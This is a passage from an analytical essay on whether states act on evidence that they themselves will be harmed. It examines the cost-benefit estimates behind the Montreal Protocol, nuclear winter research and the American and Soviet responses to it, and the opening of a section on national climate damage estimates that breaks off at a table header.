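American cuts alone would have prevented a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050 but almost none of the loss expected by 2100 if other countries produced a growing share of the chemicals, as EPA expected. The United States could delay the damage by some decades on its own, but it needed other countries to make cuts too to solve the problem.

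These are very long-range projections. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compares costs and benefits through 2075 and follows health effects as far as 2165. Such forecasts depend on guesses about how fast CFC use would have grown over a century without regulation, how much time people will spend in the sun, and whether the same cancers will still be fatal. EPA devoted part of the analysis to the question of how far into the future to count benefits. The choice matters because most of the deaths prevented would have occurred long after the costs of control were incurred.

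The discount rate matters for the same reason. Economists count a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today, and the rate determines how much less. At 2 percent a year, a benefit of $1 billion in 2075 was worth about $168 million in 1985. At 6 percent it was worth about $5 million. Sunstein notes that the American analysts chose a relatively low rate. This could be read as generosity towards future Americans, though not towards future generations elsewhere.

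Raising the discount rate from 2 to 6 percent would therefore shrink a benefit in 2075 by a factor of about 32. The benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so they would exceed the costs even after a reduction that large. The United States' case for controls was probably sound, but the trillions of dollars in the first table are far less certain than they look.

A second set of estimates suggests how uncertain such figures are. Sunstein also reports estimates for the whole world from 1987 to 2060, which build on a 1997 Canadian study. The benefits come to about $1,130 billion and the costs to $235 billion. These benefits are a third of those estimated for the United States alone, which could be right only if other countries were going to gain from ozone loss, and nobody expected that. The two studies must differ in their methods and the periods they cover. The global study counts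 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer by 2060, while the American study, which runs a century longer, counts about five million.

In 2020, EPA estimated that the full treaty, including its later, stricter limits, will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among people in the United States born between 1890 and 2100. That is fewer than half as many deaths and more than twice as many cataracts as EPA estimated in the 1980s, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different groups of people and different limits.

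### Did the calculation decide anything?

EPA's final analysis is dated August 1, 1988, almost eleven months after the Montreal meeting, and took account of comments on an earlier draft and on a rule proposed in December 1987. The calculation could therefore have influenced the negotiations only through earlier work. Sunstein points to a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the costs of control, by either industry's or EPA's estimate of those costs. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, agrees that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision to lead the international effort.

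In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes a newspaper article in which Sunstein presented Reagan as an environmental hero. Grundmann argues that officials at EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere pushed through an ambitious treaty despite long resistance from the White House. In his account, American manufacturers, already regulated at home, wanted their European competitors to face the same rules, and the Greens' first election to the German parliament helped end the European Community's opposition. This explanation does not depend on anyone having put a dollar value on skin cancers.

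For much of this, Grundmann relies on *Ozone Diplomacy*, the history by Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators. But Sunstein also relies on Benedick, who called the Council's study "a major break" in the dispute within the administration. The two accounts are compatible if the study settled an argument that other people had started and kept alive. Its findings about American deaths gave sceptical officials a reason to give way. That is decent evidence that harm to a country's own people matters, though not that a cost-benefit analysis drove the whole process.

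In May 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to international controls. He seems to have thought that Americans could escape the harm more cheaply this way. The idea met with ridicule, but it raised a serious question about excludability, because people can protect their own skin at little cost. They cannot do much for crops or fish, however, and a plan that requires everyone to cover up for the next century will leave many people unprotected.

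Sunstein's explanation also has trouble accounting for why the United States waited if it stood to gain $1,352 billion by acting alone. It had banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, but they remained in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foams and solvents, and EPA did not propose its rule to carry out the new limits until December 1987, after the treaty. Sunstein argues that the United States had essentially complied in advance, which is true of spray cans but much less clear for other uses.

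He offers several reasons why even a state that would gain from acting alone might want a treaty. The health benefits would be much larger, a public promise sends a signal to citizens and other governments, and American producers were more willing to develop substitutes if they could sell them abroad. Those reasons are plausible, and they imply that other states' behaviour mattered more to Washington than the simple version of the calculation suggests. Producers in particular did not want to give up a market that foreign competitors would then take.

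### Losses over populated countries

The Ozone Trends Panel reanalysed satellite and ground station records and found that ozone had already declined over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere. It also concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

DuPont's behaviour that month is the clearest sign that the findings had an effect. Three senators had asked the company to stop making CFCs, and on March 4, 1988, its chairman replied that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. The panel announced its results on March 15, and on March 24 DuPont said it would phase out CFC production. Little else changed in those three weeks that could explain the reversal.

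But the panel had reported where ozone was disappearing, how much had gone and what was responsible, and any of these findings might have persuaded DuPont. The company also had different concerns from a state that weighs its citizens' cancers against the cost of prevention. It had to consider its reputation and perhaps lawsuits. It had already supported an international freeze in 1986, when it was making progress with substitutes, and CFCs were not especially profitable. The panel's findings may have determined when DuPont made its decision, but commercial considerations had made that decision much easier.

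Governments took longer, but in London in June 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. The European Community, which had wanted only a freeze three years earlier, now pressed for a clear timetable. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British producer that had encouraged its government to resist, by then saw substitutes as a commercial opportunity.

In April 1991 the head of EPA, William Reilly, announced that new NASA measurements showed ozone over the United States had thinned by 4 to 5 percent in about twelve years. Earlier studies had found a loss of 1 to 3 percent. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely* that Reilly expected another 200,000 Americans to die of skin cancer over fifty years. EPA had earlier projected a total of about 200,000 additional deaths by 2165 if the world halved its CFCs.

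In February 1992, NASA scientists reported very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms as chlorine destroys ozone, over eastern Canada and northern New England. They warned that a hole might open over the Arctic. The same month, President George H. W. Bush announced that American producers would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995. No Arctic hole appeared that spring. In November, governments meeting in Copenhagen moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996.

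This episode fits the claim about victims better than any other part of the ozone history. The United States responded quickly to warnings about its own territory and Canada, even though one of them described something that had not happened. But the evidence raised the estimated size of the harm as well as changing where it was expected to fall, and both changes increased the expected harm to the United States. The episode therefore can't show that where the losses fell mattered more than how large they were. By 1992 the chemical industry was also well on the way to replacing CFCs, and bringing forward a phase-out it had already accepted was a much smaller step than the one governments had faced in 1987.

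### Countries with similar risks and different positions

Ozone loss reached every state, but it threatened some much more than others. The loss was greatest towards the poles and small in the tropics, where ultraviolet light was already strongest because the sun is higher and the ozone layer naturally thinner. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so the countries most at risk were those with many light-skinned people living outside the tropics under a strong sun, such as Australia and the United States.

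Developing countries had a smaller and less visible stake in the Montreal Protocol than the United States, but they still stood to gain from it. Sunstein infers that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had relatively little to gain, which is reasonable for skin cancer but too strong for ozone loss in general. Dark skin does not protect against cataracts, and ultraviolet light also harms crops and marine life. Global estimates put damage to fisheries, agriculture and materials at $459 billion, compared with $333 billion for skin cancer deaths and $339 billion for cataracts and nonfatal cancers.

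Magraw thinks cooperation was more likely on ozone than on climate change because climate change divides states much more sharply into winners and losers, at least in the short run. Warming might make some cold northern land more productive, but no state expected a similar benefit from more ultraviolet light. Some states would lose little from ozone depletion, but none had a reason to welcome it, so the negotiations did not face opposition from states that expected to gain from the damage.

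Differences in exposure do not explain why European governments disagreed about controlling CFCs. Britain, France and Italy led the European Community's resistance and urged waiting and learning more, while Norway and Finland joined the United States, Canada and New Zealand in demanding strict controls. The British were not obviously safer from ultraviolet light than the Norwegians, but Britain had a valuable CFC export trade and was home to ICI, one of the world's largest producers. France and Italy also had CFC industries to protect. This small comparison shows that governments could take opposite sides despite having the same evidence about victims. Political scientists have since tested statistically how far exposure and cost each account for such positions.

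British scientists discovered the ozone hole, but the discovery did not change the British government's position. Sunstein allows that Europeans may have misunderstood their own costs and benefits in the 1980s. If so, the American projections had taught them little about the harm to their own citizens. The talks may have helped by exposing governments to information that some had neglected. But according to Grundmann, Britain opposed regulation until after Montreal and joined only because other members of the European Community had outmanoeuvred it. It accepted the result when Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher took up environmental causes.

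Thatcher changed her position after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported ozone losses at northern latitudes, as one would expect if news of a country's own exposure changes its policy. But ICI was also discovering a market for CFC substitutes at the time. Both developments pushed Britain in the same direction within about two years, so we cannot tell from Britain's history alone how much each one mattered.

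### The terms for developing countries

India and China objected to giving up cheap refrigeration to repair damage that other countries had done. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Their argument was about fairness rather than skin colour or latitude, though it would also have suited a country that expected little harm from ozone loss.

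Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their demand was rising, and factories could move to any country that stayed outside the treaty. Cuts in rich countries might therefore just shift CFC production and use elsewhere. In response, the negotiators included Article 5 in the Montreal Protocol, which let developing countries delay their obligations for ten years to meet "basic domestic needs", as long as they used no more than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. They would then have another ten years to halve their use.

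The ceiling would have allowed China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, to use some 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world consumed in 1986. This potential gave them bargaining power out of proportion to their existing emissions. The grace period did not persuade either country to join.

Critics complained that the treaty's original terms were vague and postponed the hard questions, including who would pay. In London in 1990, governments set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs of replacing CFCs in developing countries. They agreed on a three-year budget of $160 million, which could rise to $240 million as more countries joined, mainly to allow for China and India. Sunstein's figure of $400 million for the fund's initial size is too high. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

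If EPA's figures are right, the fund was a bargain for the United States. The treaty was worth $2,202 billion more to the country than acting alone, and the fund's entire budget for the first three years, which other rich countries helped pay for, was about a hundredth of 1 percent of that. Even so, the Bush administration opposed new money for the fund until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for similar payments on climate change.

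The treaty also penalised countries for staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also had to restrict exports to non-members. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs, but it would lose its largest markets for them, and a country that made none might have trouble buying them. DuPont had reason to favour broad participation too, since it had warned that production might otherwise move to states that had not signed.

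In terms of the earlier model, the fund lowered the cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, and the trade restrictions reduced the gain from continuing to use them. Neither depended on persuading India or China that ozone loss would harm them more than they had believed. Evidence of harm to Americans may have helped bring these countries into the treaty indirectly, by giving the United States a reason to pay, but the main change for India and China was in the terms they were offered.

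### The ozone layer today

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to where they were before the ozone hole. The last full UN assessment, from 2022, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

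The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. It followed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over Antarctica. The ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

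Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to last until the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research finding that space debris and growing emissions of ozone-depleting feedstocks could delay recovery by up to a decade. Feedstocks are chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The Montreal Protocol largely exempts them from its limits because its negotiators assumed that very little would escape into the air.

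## Did nuclear winter research persuade the superpowers that attacking would harm themselves?

States build nuclear weapons to be able to hurt an enemy, whereas the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer was unintended. Before 1983, the main reason a government planning a nuclear attack had to fear for its own people was that the enemy would strike back. It might hope to escape most of the harm if it could destroy the enemy's weapons first or frighten the enemy's leaders into surrender. Nuclear winter research suggested that this hope was false, because the attack itself would wreck the attacker's climate. Self-deterrence is the term for a state holding back from an attack because its own weapons would harm it.

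If evidence about who bears a harm changes what states do, nuclear winter research should have had a large effect. It implied that neither of the two states best able to cause the disaster could escape it.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion above a city can start fires over a wide area at once, which produce black, oily smoke. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a 1983 Foreign Affairs article by the astronomer Carl Sagan, compares the smoke column of a firestorm to the draught in a fireplace. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low, but a strong enough fire can lift soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground below dark and cold. Ground-level explosions, which an attacker would use against missile silos, also throw up fine dust that can stay aloft for about a year.

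Harvests would fail well before the fields froze. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by only about 1°C on average, but it brought hard frosts to Europe and America, where people remembered 1816 as the year without a summer. Sagan reports that cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that cooling of 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States. Countries that escaped the cold might still starve, because much of the world's traded grain comes from the northern countries that would be at war. Japan, for example, imported 75 percent of its food.

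The superpowers exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before the 1963 test ban without any such effect. But they spread those tests over many years and held them over deserts, coral atolls and tundra, where little could burn. Researchers who studied the aftermath of nuclear war focused on fallout and ozone loss until 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke the fires would make.

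### The TTAPS calculations

In December 1983, the journal Science published the first estimates of the cooling, in a study known as TTAPS after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. TTAPS examined several dozen imaginary wars, and Sagan's article describes five of them. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

| Case | Megatons | Explosions | Share of megatons on cities and industry |
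|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline: military targets and cities | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| 11. Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| 14. Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 16. Military targets only, severe assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| 17. Military targets and cities, severe assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

In the baseline case, temperatures fell by up to 30°C within weeks and stayed below freezing for about three months. Even the mildest of the five cases produced a drop of around 10°C, which is comparable to an ice age but would last only months.

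The attack on cities surprised the researchers most. It used 0.8 percent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals and still darkened and froze the northern hemisphere. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment prepared with other US intelligence agencies, puts the smoke from this attack at about 130 million tons. The baseline war used fifty times the explosive power and produced 225 million tons.

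But the two cases rest on different assumptions about smoke. According to the notes to Sagan's table, 3.3 percent of the material that burned in the inner cities rose as smoke in the 100-megaton attack, compared with 1.1 percent in the baseline war. At the baseline rate, the smaller attack would have produced only about 43 million tons of smoke, less than half the roughly 100 million at which Sagan believed severe effects began. The finding that a small war could ruin the climate was therefore much less secure than the finding that a large one could.

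TTAPS also showed less about who would be harmed than the public discussion implied. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985) told Congress that the model's only dimension was altitude. It left out oceans and coastlines and spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. It could estimate an average temperature for the northern land masses, but not whether Kansas would be colder than Ukraine or how long smoke would take to travel between them. Sagan had good reasons to expect the smoke to spread, including early work with three-dimensional models, but the best-known numbers were averages.

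### Suicide without retaliation

Sagan argued that the results made a surprise attack irrational, describing it as national suicide even if the victim did nothing in return. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. An attacker would need two or three warheads to be confident of destroying each of these targets, so a disarming strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. Sagan placed the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly between 500 and 2,000, so the attacker's strike alone would probably cross it. The attacker might have ten days of victory before the wind carried the cold and darkness to its own territory.

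In ordinary deterrence, an attacker is harmed only if the other side decides to retaliate. A reckless leader in the Kremlin or the White House might persuade himself that the enemy would give in after losing its missiles. But in a nuclear winter, smoke from his own attack would harm his country even if the enemy did give in.

The self-deterrence argument is weakest for a disarming strike, the attack Sagan most wanted to rule out. He estimated that severe cooling would take a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 powerful ones at ground level. A disarming strike would aim at silos, many of which stand in American farmland and brush, and 2,200 warheads, near the lower end of his ground-level range, might not throw up enough dust. Sagan replied that forests and towns near other targets would catch fire, especially in Europe and Asia, which is plausible. Even so, self-deterrence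 is strongest against burning a hundred cities, and an attacker who did that could already expect terrible retaliation.

CIA analysts also noted that there may be no sharp threshold. The cooling depends on how much soot reaches the upper air, which varies with the targets, the season and the weather, so the damage may increase gradually. A leader who expects gradual damage can tell himself that a somewhat smaller attack will do less harm at home.

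### Would it weaken deterrence too?

A threshold could also help an attacker who stayed below it. Suppose 1,000 warheads would bring on the catastrophe. One side attacks with 800, and the victim has 500 left. If the victim fires more than 200, it destroys its own survivors' harvests as well as the attacker's, so the attacker may count on the victim to hold back. If the attacker had used 1,500 warheads, the attack alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, and retaliating would do the victim little further harm. In this example, the prospect of nuclear winter discourages very large attacks but may make medium-sized ones more tempting.

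Sagan considered whether a state might be tempted to launch a first strike small enough to stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, and he thought the temptation weak. Neither superpower could destroy the other's forces with so few warheads, and the victim could respond by striking a few important cities, or wait some months for the air to clear and then strike massively. He was less sure about Britain, France and China, because an attacker might destroy their fixed weapons without crossing the threshold, though British and French missile submarines would survive.

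The CIA's analysts took the problem more seriously. They wrote that if a threshold for nuclear winter existed, deterrence based on threatening to retaliate with many warheads would be meaningless, and a disarming first strike would be less attractive. A low threshold would also undermine NATO's plans to use nuclear weapons if its armies were losing to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. NATO would then have to depend more on its conventional forces. An American official could therefore accept that nuclear winter would be a disaster for everyone and still worry that belief in it would help the Soviet Union.

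A state that learned it could not escape the harm from one weapon might also look for another that would harm it less, rather than give up the option to attack. Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding would start fewer fires, and several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. Sagan called them the perfect first-strike weapon after TTAPS, and thought an enemy would find them very provocative. The CIA thought Soviet leaders who took the danger seriously might also turn to conventional forces or biological weapons. In the earlier model, these are all ways for a state to protect itself.

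Protecting the population after the event looked much harder. Sagan judged that most households, even in rich countries, could not afford a shelter that would keep a family alive for up to a year, and that those who had one would emerge to a land without crops. Missile defences would have to be nearly perfect. Optimists expected 5 to 30 percent of warheads to get through, and the arsenals were so large that this could be enough to trigger the catastrophe. On this evidence, the harm was close to non-excludable for a state that fought with the weapons of 1983.

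### Milder cold and wider famine

Later models lowered the estimates of cooling. By the end of 1984, calculations that included the oceans' warmth gave falls of around 10°C instead of 30°C. That December, the US National Academy of Sciences reported a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but stressed how little anyone knew about the amount of smoke, its height and how quickly rain would remove it. One study for the Pentagon estimated that wildfires around 3,500 hypothetical targets would produce between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke, depending on the month, than TTAPS had assumed for comparable fires. The study did not cover burning cities, which were the more important source of smoke.

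In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research concluded in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that the apocalyptic version of the theory now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". Their three-dimensional model still produced summer temperature drops in the northern mid-latitudes large enough to ruin crops, an outcome that people began to call nuclear autumn. The revised forecast weakened the case for self-deterrence more than the case for fearing nuclear war, because an attacker that expected crop failures could not be sure of destroying itself.

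In 1985 the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, which found that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, and that many of the deaths would be in countries that no bomb had hit. These countries would lose imports of food and fertiliser as well as their own harvests. Sagan had already warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse without any explosion on their territory, and hoped that pressure from such countries on the nuclear powers might be "at least marginally significant".

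Between 1983 and 1986, researchers became less certain that the attacker would destroy itself and more certain that bystander countries would suffer. If the weaker form of the claim about victims is right, this should have reduced the research's influence on the superpowers, because the countries newly shown to be in danger had no missiles to give up.

More recent work again suggests that a severe nuclear winter is possible. In Nature Food in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the resulting famine country by country. In the smallest war they modeled, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people, and 255 million have no food by the end of the second year if international trade stops. A much larger war between the same countries kills 164 million people directly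 and leaves about 2.5 billion without food. A war between the United States and Russia kills 360 million directly and leaves more than 5 billion without food.

Xia and colleagues' results by country show that the countries that cause a nuclear winter can lose much less food than others. In one scenario, a medium-sized war between India and Pakistan cuts the calories available from crops and fish by 30 to 86 percent in the nuclear-armed states farther north, including the United States, Russia and China. The cut is less than 10 percent in India and Pakistan, because warmer countries can cool by several degrees and still grow food. The two combatants would suffer most of the direct destruction, but the climatic harm would fall mainly on other countries. That harm therefore gives Washington, Moscow and Beijing a stronger selfish reason to prevent such a war than it gives Delhi or Islamabad to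 avoid starting one.

These estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists still dispute. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning urban area in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. They concluded that a war with 100 small weapons would have little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other researchers who expect a severe winter objected that no firestorm developed in the simulation because the area contained far less fuel than a dense South Asian city. Reisner's group defended its assumptions. Nobody can run a full-scale experiment to resolve the dispute, and the fires of 1945 left few useful measurements.

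The US National Academies returned to the subject in 2025 in a report to Congress, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It found large gaps in knowledge at each step, from the choice of targets to the amount of fuel in modern cities and the response of food supplies, and called for coordinated research to fill them. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly had voted to create its own scientific panel, which is due to report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection from an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, describes the panel as part of an international effort to update the assessment. France, Russia and Britain voted against creating the panel. They may have had several reasons, but the vote hardly suggests that nuclear-armed states want more evidence about who would suffer.

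### The countries that might fare better

Nuclear winter would harm some states more than others. In 1983 Sagan named Argentina, Australia and South Africa as countries where farming might survive at first if the effects in the southern hemisphere were small. Xia and colleagues found that Australia and New Zealand would have enough food even in the worst case. Australians get many of their calories from wheat, which tolerates cool weather, and both countries normally produce far more food than they eat.

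News reports have since turned this into a prediction that only two countries would survive. Gazeta.ru's *Исследование показало, что ядерную войну переживут только две страны* ("Study shows that only two countries will survive a nuclear war", 2026) takes the claim from the British newspaper the Mirror and the American author Annie Jacobsen. Neither country could expect to carry on as before. Australia, for example, has grain but imports most of its fuel, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could send shocks through food, water, power and financial systems far from the explosions.

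Differences between the superpowers matter much more to the argument about self-deterrence than the relative safety of Australia, which has no nuclear weapons. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that the Soviet Union would suffer more than the United States. The CIA considered the same possibility and explained that prevailing winds would carry smoke from America and Europe over the Soviet Union before smoke from Soviet cities reached America. Much Soviet farmland also lay far to the north, where the growing season is short and crops can tolerate less cooling.

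Such a difference would make self-deterrence unequal. A Soviet attack on North America would put smoke upwind of Soviet territory, while smoke from an American attack on the Soviet Union would have to cross the Pacific before reaching America. If states respond to their own harm, the research should have worried Moscow more than Washington. It might have made some Americans feel safer, since it suggested that the Soviet Union had a stronger reason not to start a war. The two governments' reactions offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret.

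### Washington's response

Congress required the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter, and Weinberger delivered the report in March 1985. He accepted that a major nuclear attack could cool the northern mid-latitudes, but stressed that nobody could say by how much or for how long. He quoted a Pentagon advisory panel as saying that existing knowledge could not rule out either months of freezing or no long-term effect at all.

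He concluded that American policy was sound and that the possibility of nuclear winter made it more urgent. The United States already aimed to deter nuclear war. It was replacing older weapons with more accurate, lower-yield ones, which would start fewer fires, and it did not target populations as such. He said the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, might reduce the climatic danger more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

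Weinberger had adopted these policies for reasons other than nuclear winter, and he said so. Over the previous twenty years, the number of weapons in the American stockpile had fallen by about 30 percent, and their total explosive power by nearly a factor of four. The trend towards smaller weapons had begun long before 1983, so its continuation after that year isn't evidence that the theory changed American plans. The civil defence agency also thought it impractical to change its preparations until the science improved.

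The report rejected the idea that climatic effects alone would deter the Soviet Union. Weinberger argued that the United States could not relax its standards in the hope that they would, since nobody knew whether Soviet leaders expected a nuclear winter from every kind of attack or how they would behave in a crisis. This objection is reasonable, because self-deterrence works only on a leader who believes that attacking would harm his own country, and the other side has to guess whether he does.

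The clearest new commitment was to research. Pentagon spending on nuclear winter rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and declassified documents show that officials kept studying it after public interest had faded. The National Security Archive highlights a 1988 study by several US agencies that projected severe disruption of food production, processing and distribution. Officials evidently thought the danger worth investigating, even though it had not changed their strategy.

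Reagan spoke about nuclear winter with more feeling than his defense secretary did. He called it "theoretically possible", and in a February 1985 interview with the New York Times he brought up the year without a summer and asked what a nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could cause that. But he had already said in April 1982, before TTAPS, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he announced his missile defense plan in March 1983. Nuclear winter seems to have given him a vivid new argument for views he already held.

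### What Soviet leaders believed

In December 1984 the CIA and its partner agencies did not expect nuclear winter research alone to change Soviet nuclear policy. They reasoned that Soviet leaders were not yet convinced by the evidence and saw no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes in response. Three months later Weinberger complained that if the Soviets thought the issue might affect their strategy, they had hidden it well. Each government could therefore cite the other's inaction as a reason to keep its own policy.

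Soviet public statements were far more alarming than TTAPS. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet modeller, said that a nuclear war of any size would wipe out humanity or leave it in worse than prehistoric conditions. His group claimed that 100 to 150 megatons would be enough. According to the CIA, the Soviet calculations used a simplified American model and assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, compared with 100 to 300 million in TTAPS. The calculations showed temperatures over the United States falling by about 40°C. Soviet scientists privately admitted errors but repeated the results in public.

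The CIA concluded that Soviet officials publicised nuclear winter abroad mainly as propaganda. The Soviet Union wanted Western scientists to convince their own publics and governments that the United States had too many weapons. This would explain why it promoted the finding while building an arsenal designed for massive early strikes. The policy depended on other people believing in nuclear winter, whether or not Soviet leaders did.

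The assessment suggests a way to tell whether Soviet planners believed in nuclear winter. If they did, they would need to feed survivors for about a year, so a large increase in food stocks for civil defence might be an early sign that the idea was influencing them. The CIA also expected them to resist the theory because it contradicted a military doctrine based on striking first and heavily. Officials would probably demand a standard of proof that scientists could not meet. The more a government would have to give up by accepting a finding, the easier it will find it to doubt the science, regardless of who bears the harm.

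Both American documents are limited as evidence about Moscow because they came from the rival government, which had reasons to play down the finding. The CIA also acknowledged that it did not know what Soviet leaders thought privately, but it knew of a way the research could reach them. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the Soviet work, said that he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. He later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, after the assessment was complete.

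Gorbachev later gave the theory considerable credit. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that Russian and American models had shown that nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus" to people of honour and morality to act. He had signed the 1987 treaty eliminating ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty cutting long-range weapons.

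Gorbachev's testimony deserves weight because he made the decisions, but he gave it nine years after leaving office and it shows him in a good light. He also had other strong reasons to want arms control, including the cost of the arms race to a weak economy and the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which gave him direct experience of radioactive contamination. He spoke of a threat to all life and of a moral duty, and did not say that Soviet planners had discovered that a first strike would starve their own people. If he was right about his motives, nuclear winter research influenced him at least partly through concern for humanity, which the model of self-interested states leaves out.

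### Did the theory affect arms control?

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much difference the research made. Theodore Rueter and Thomas Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), found that hawks and doves each used the theory to support what they already believed. The documents from 1983 to 1985 fit this well. Sagan concluded from the theory that the superpowers should cut their arsenals by more than 90 percent, while Weinberger took it as a reason for better weapons and missile defences. Sagan thought those defences would let through enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter anyway.

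The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) that the theory did influence both the United States and the Soviet Union. There is good evidence that it led Congress to demand answers from the Pentagon, brought American and Soviet scientists together, and gave opponents of the arms race an argument that governments had to address in public. Rueter and Kalil's finding is compatible with this, because an argument can strengthen one side in a dispute without converting anybody on the other. It is harder to tell whether the theory changed what either government wanted to do with its weapons.

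The size of the arsenals suggests that the research did little to persuade the superpowers. Sagan counted close to 50,000 American and Soviet warheads in 1983. The world now has about 12,000, which is far fewer but still well above the 500 to 2,000 at which he thought the danger began. The 1991 treaty still allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Governments that fully accepted his argument would have had little reason to stop there.

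Self-deterrence, however, is about whether a state attacks. A leader could be convinced that attacking would be suicidal and still keep thousands of weapons to deter others. Neither superpower attacked the other with nuclear weapons before or after 1983, so we can't tell from their conduct whether the research made them more cautious.

Both governments also expected enormous harm from a nuclear war before they learned that soot from the fires might cool the climate. Estimates of immediate deaths already ranged from several hundred million to 1.1 billion, many of them American and Soviet. In the earlier model, once the harm to a state exceeds what it could gain, more harm does not change its choice. The prospect of nuclear winter could therefore change the decision only for leaders who thought they could win by striking first and avoiding retaliation. There may have been few such leaders,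 and the theory's predictions were least certain for the kind of attack they would have planned.

Governments have continued to change their political use of the theory as their interests shift. In the 1980s, Soviet officials told the world that nuclear winter was a proven fact. According to Gazeta.ru, the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, has since issued a statement accusing the West of pointlessly trying to frighten Russia with the theory.

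## Which states did climate research expect to lose or gain, and did they act accordingly?

Climate change allows a broader comparison than nuclear winter, where the research mattered mainly to two governments that made their decisions in secret. Since the 1990s, economists have estimated what warming will cost individual countries and have drastically revised some of those estimates. Almost every government has also had to take a public position on cutting emissions. If states respond to the harm they expect to suffer themselves, the expected losers should have pressed for cuts and the expected winners should have resisted them.

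### Adding up the damage sector by sector

William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated each region's losses sector by sector in *Warming the World* (2000), which featured prominently in later arguments about the Kyoto Protocol. They estimated what each region would pay to avoid 2.5°C of warming, which they expected by about 2100. They covered farming, coasts, energy and other weather-dependent business, health, outdoor leisure, settlements and ecosystems, and the risk of a catastrophe. The table gives their results as percentages of each region's output, with gains shown as negative numbers.

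| Region | Catastrophe risk | All other effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
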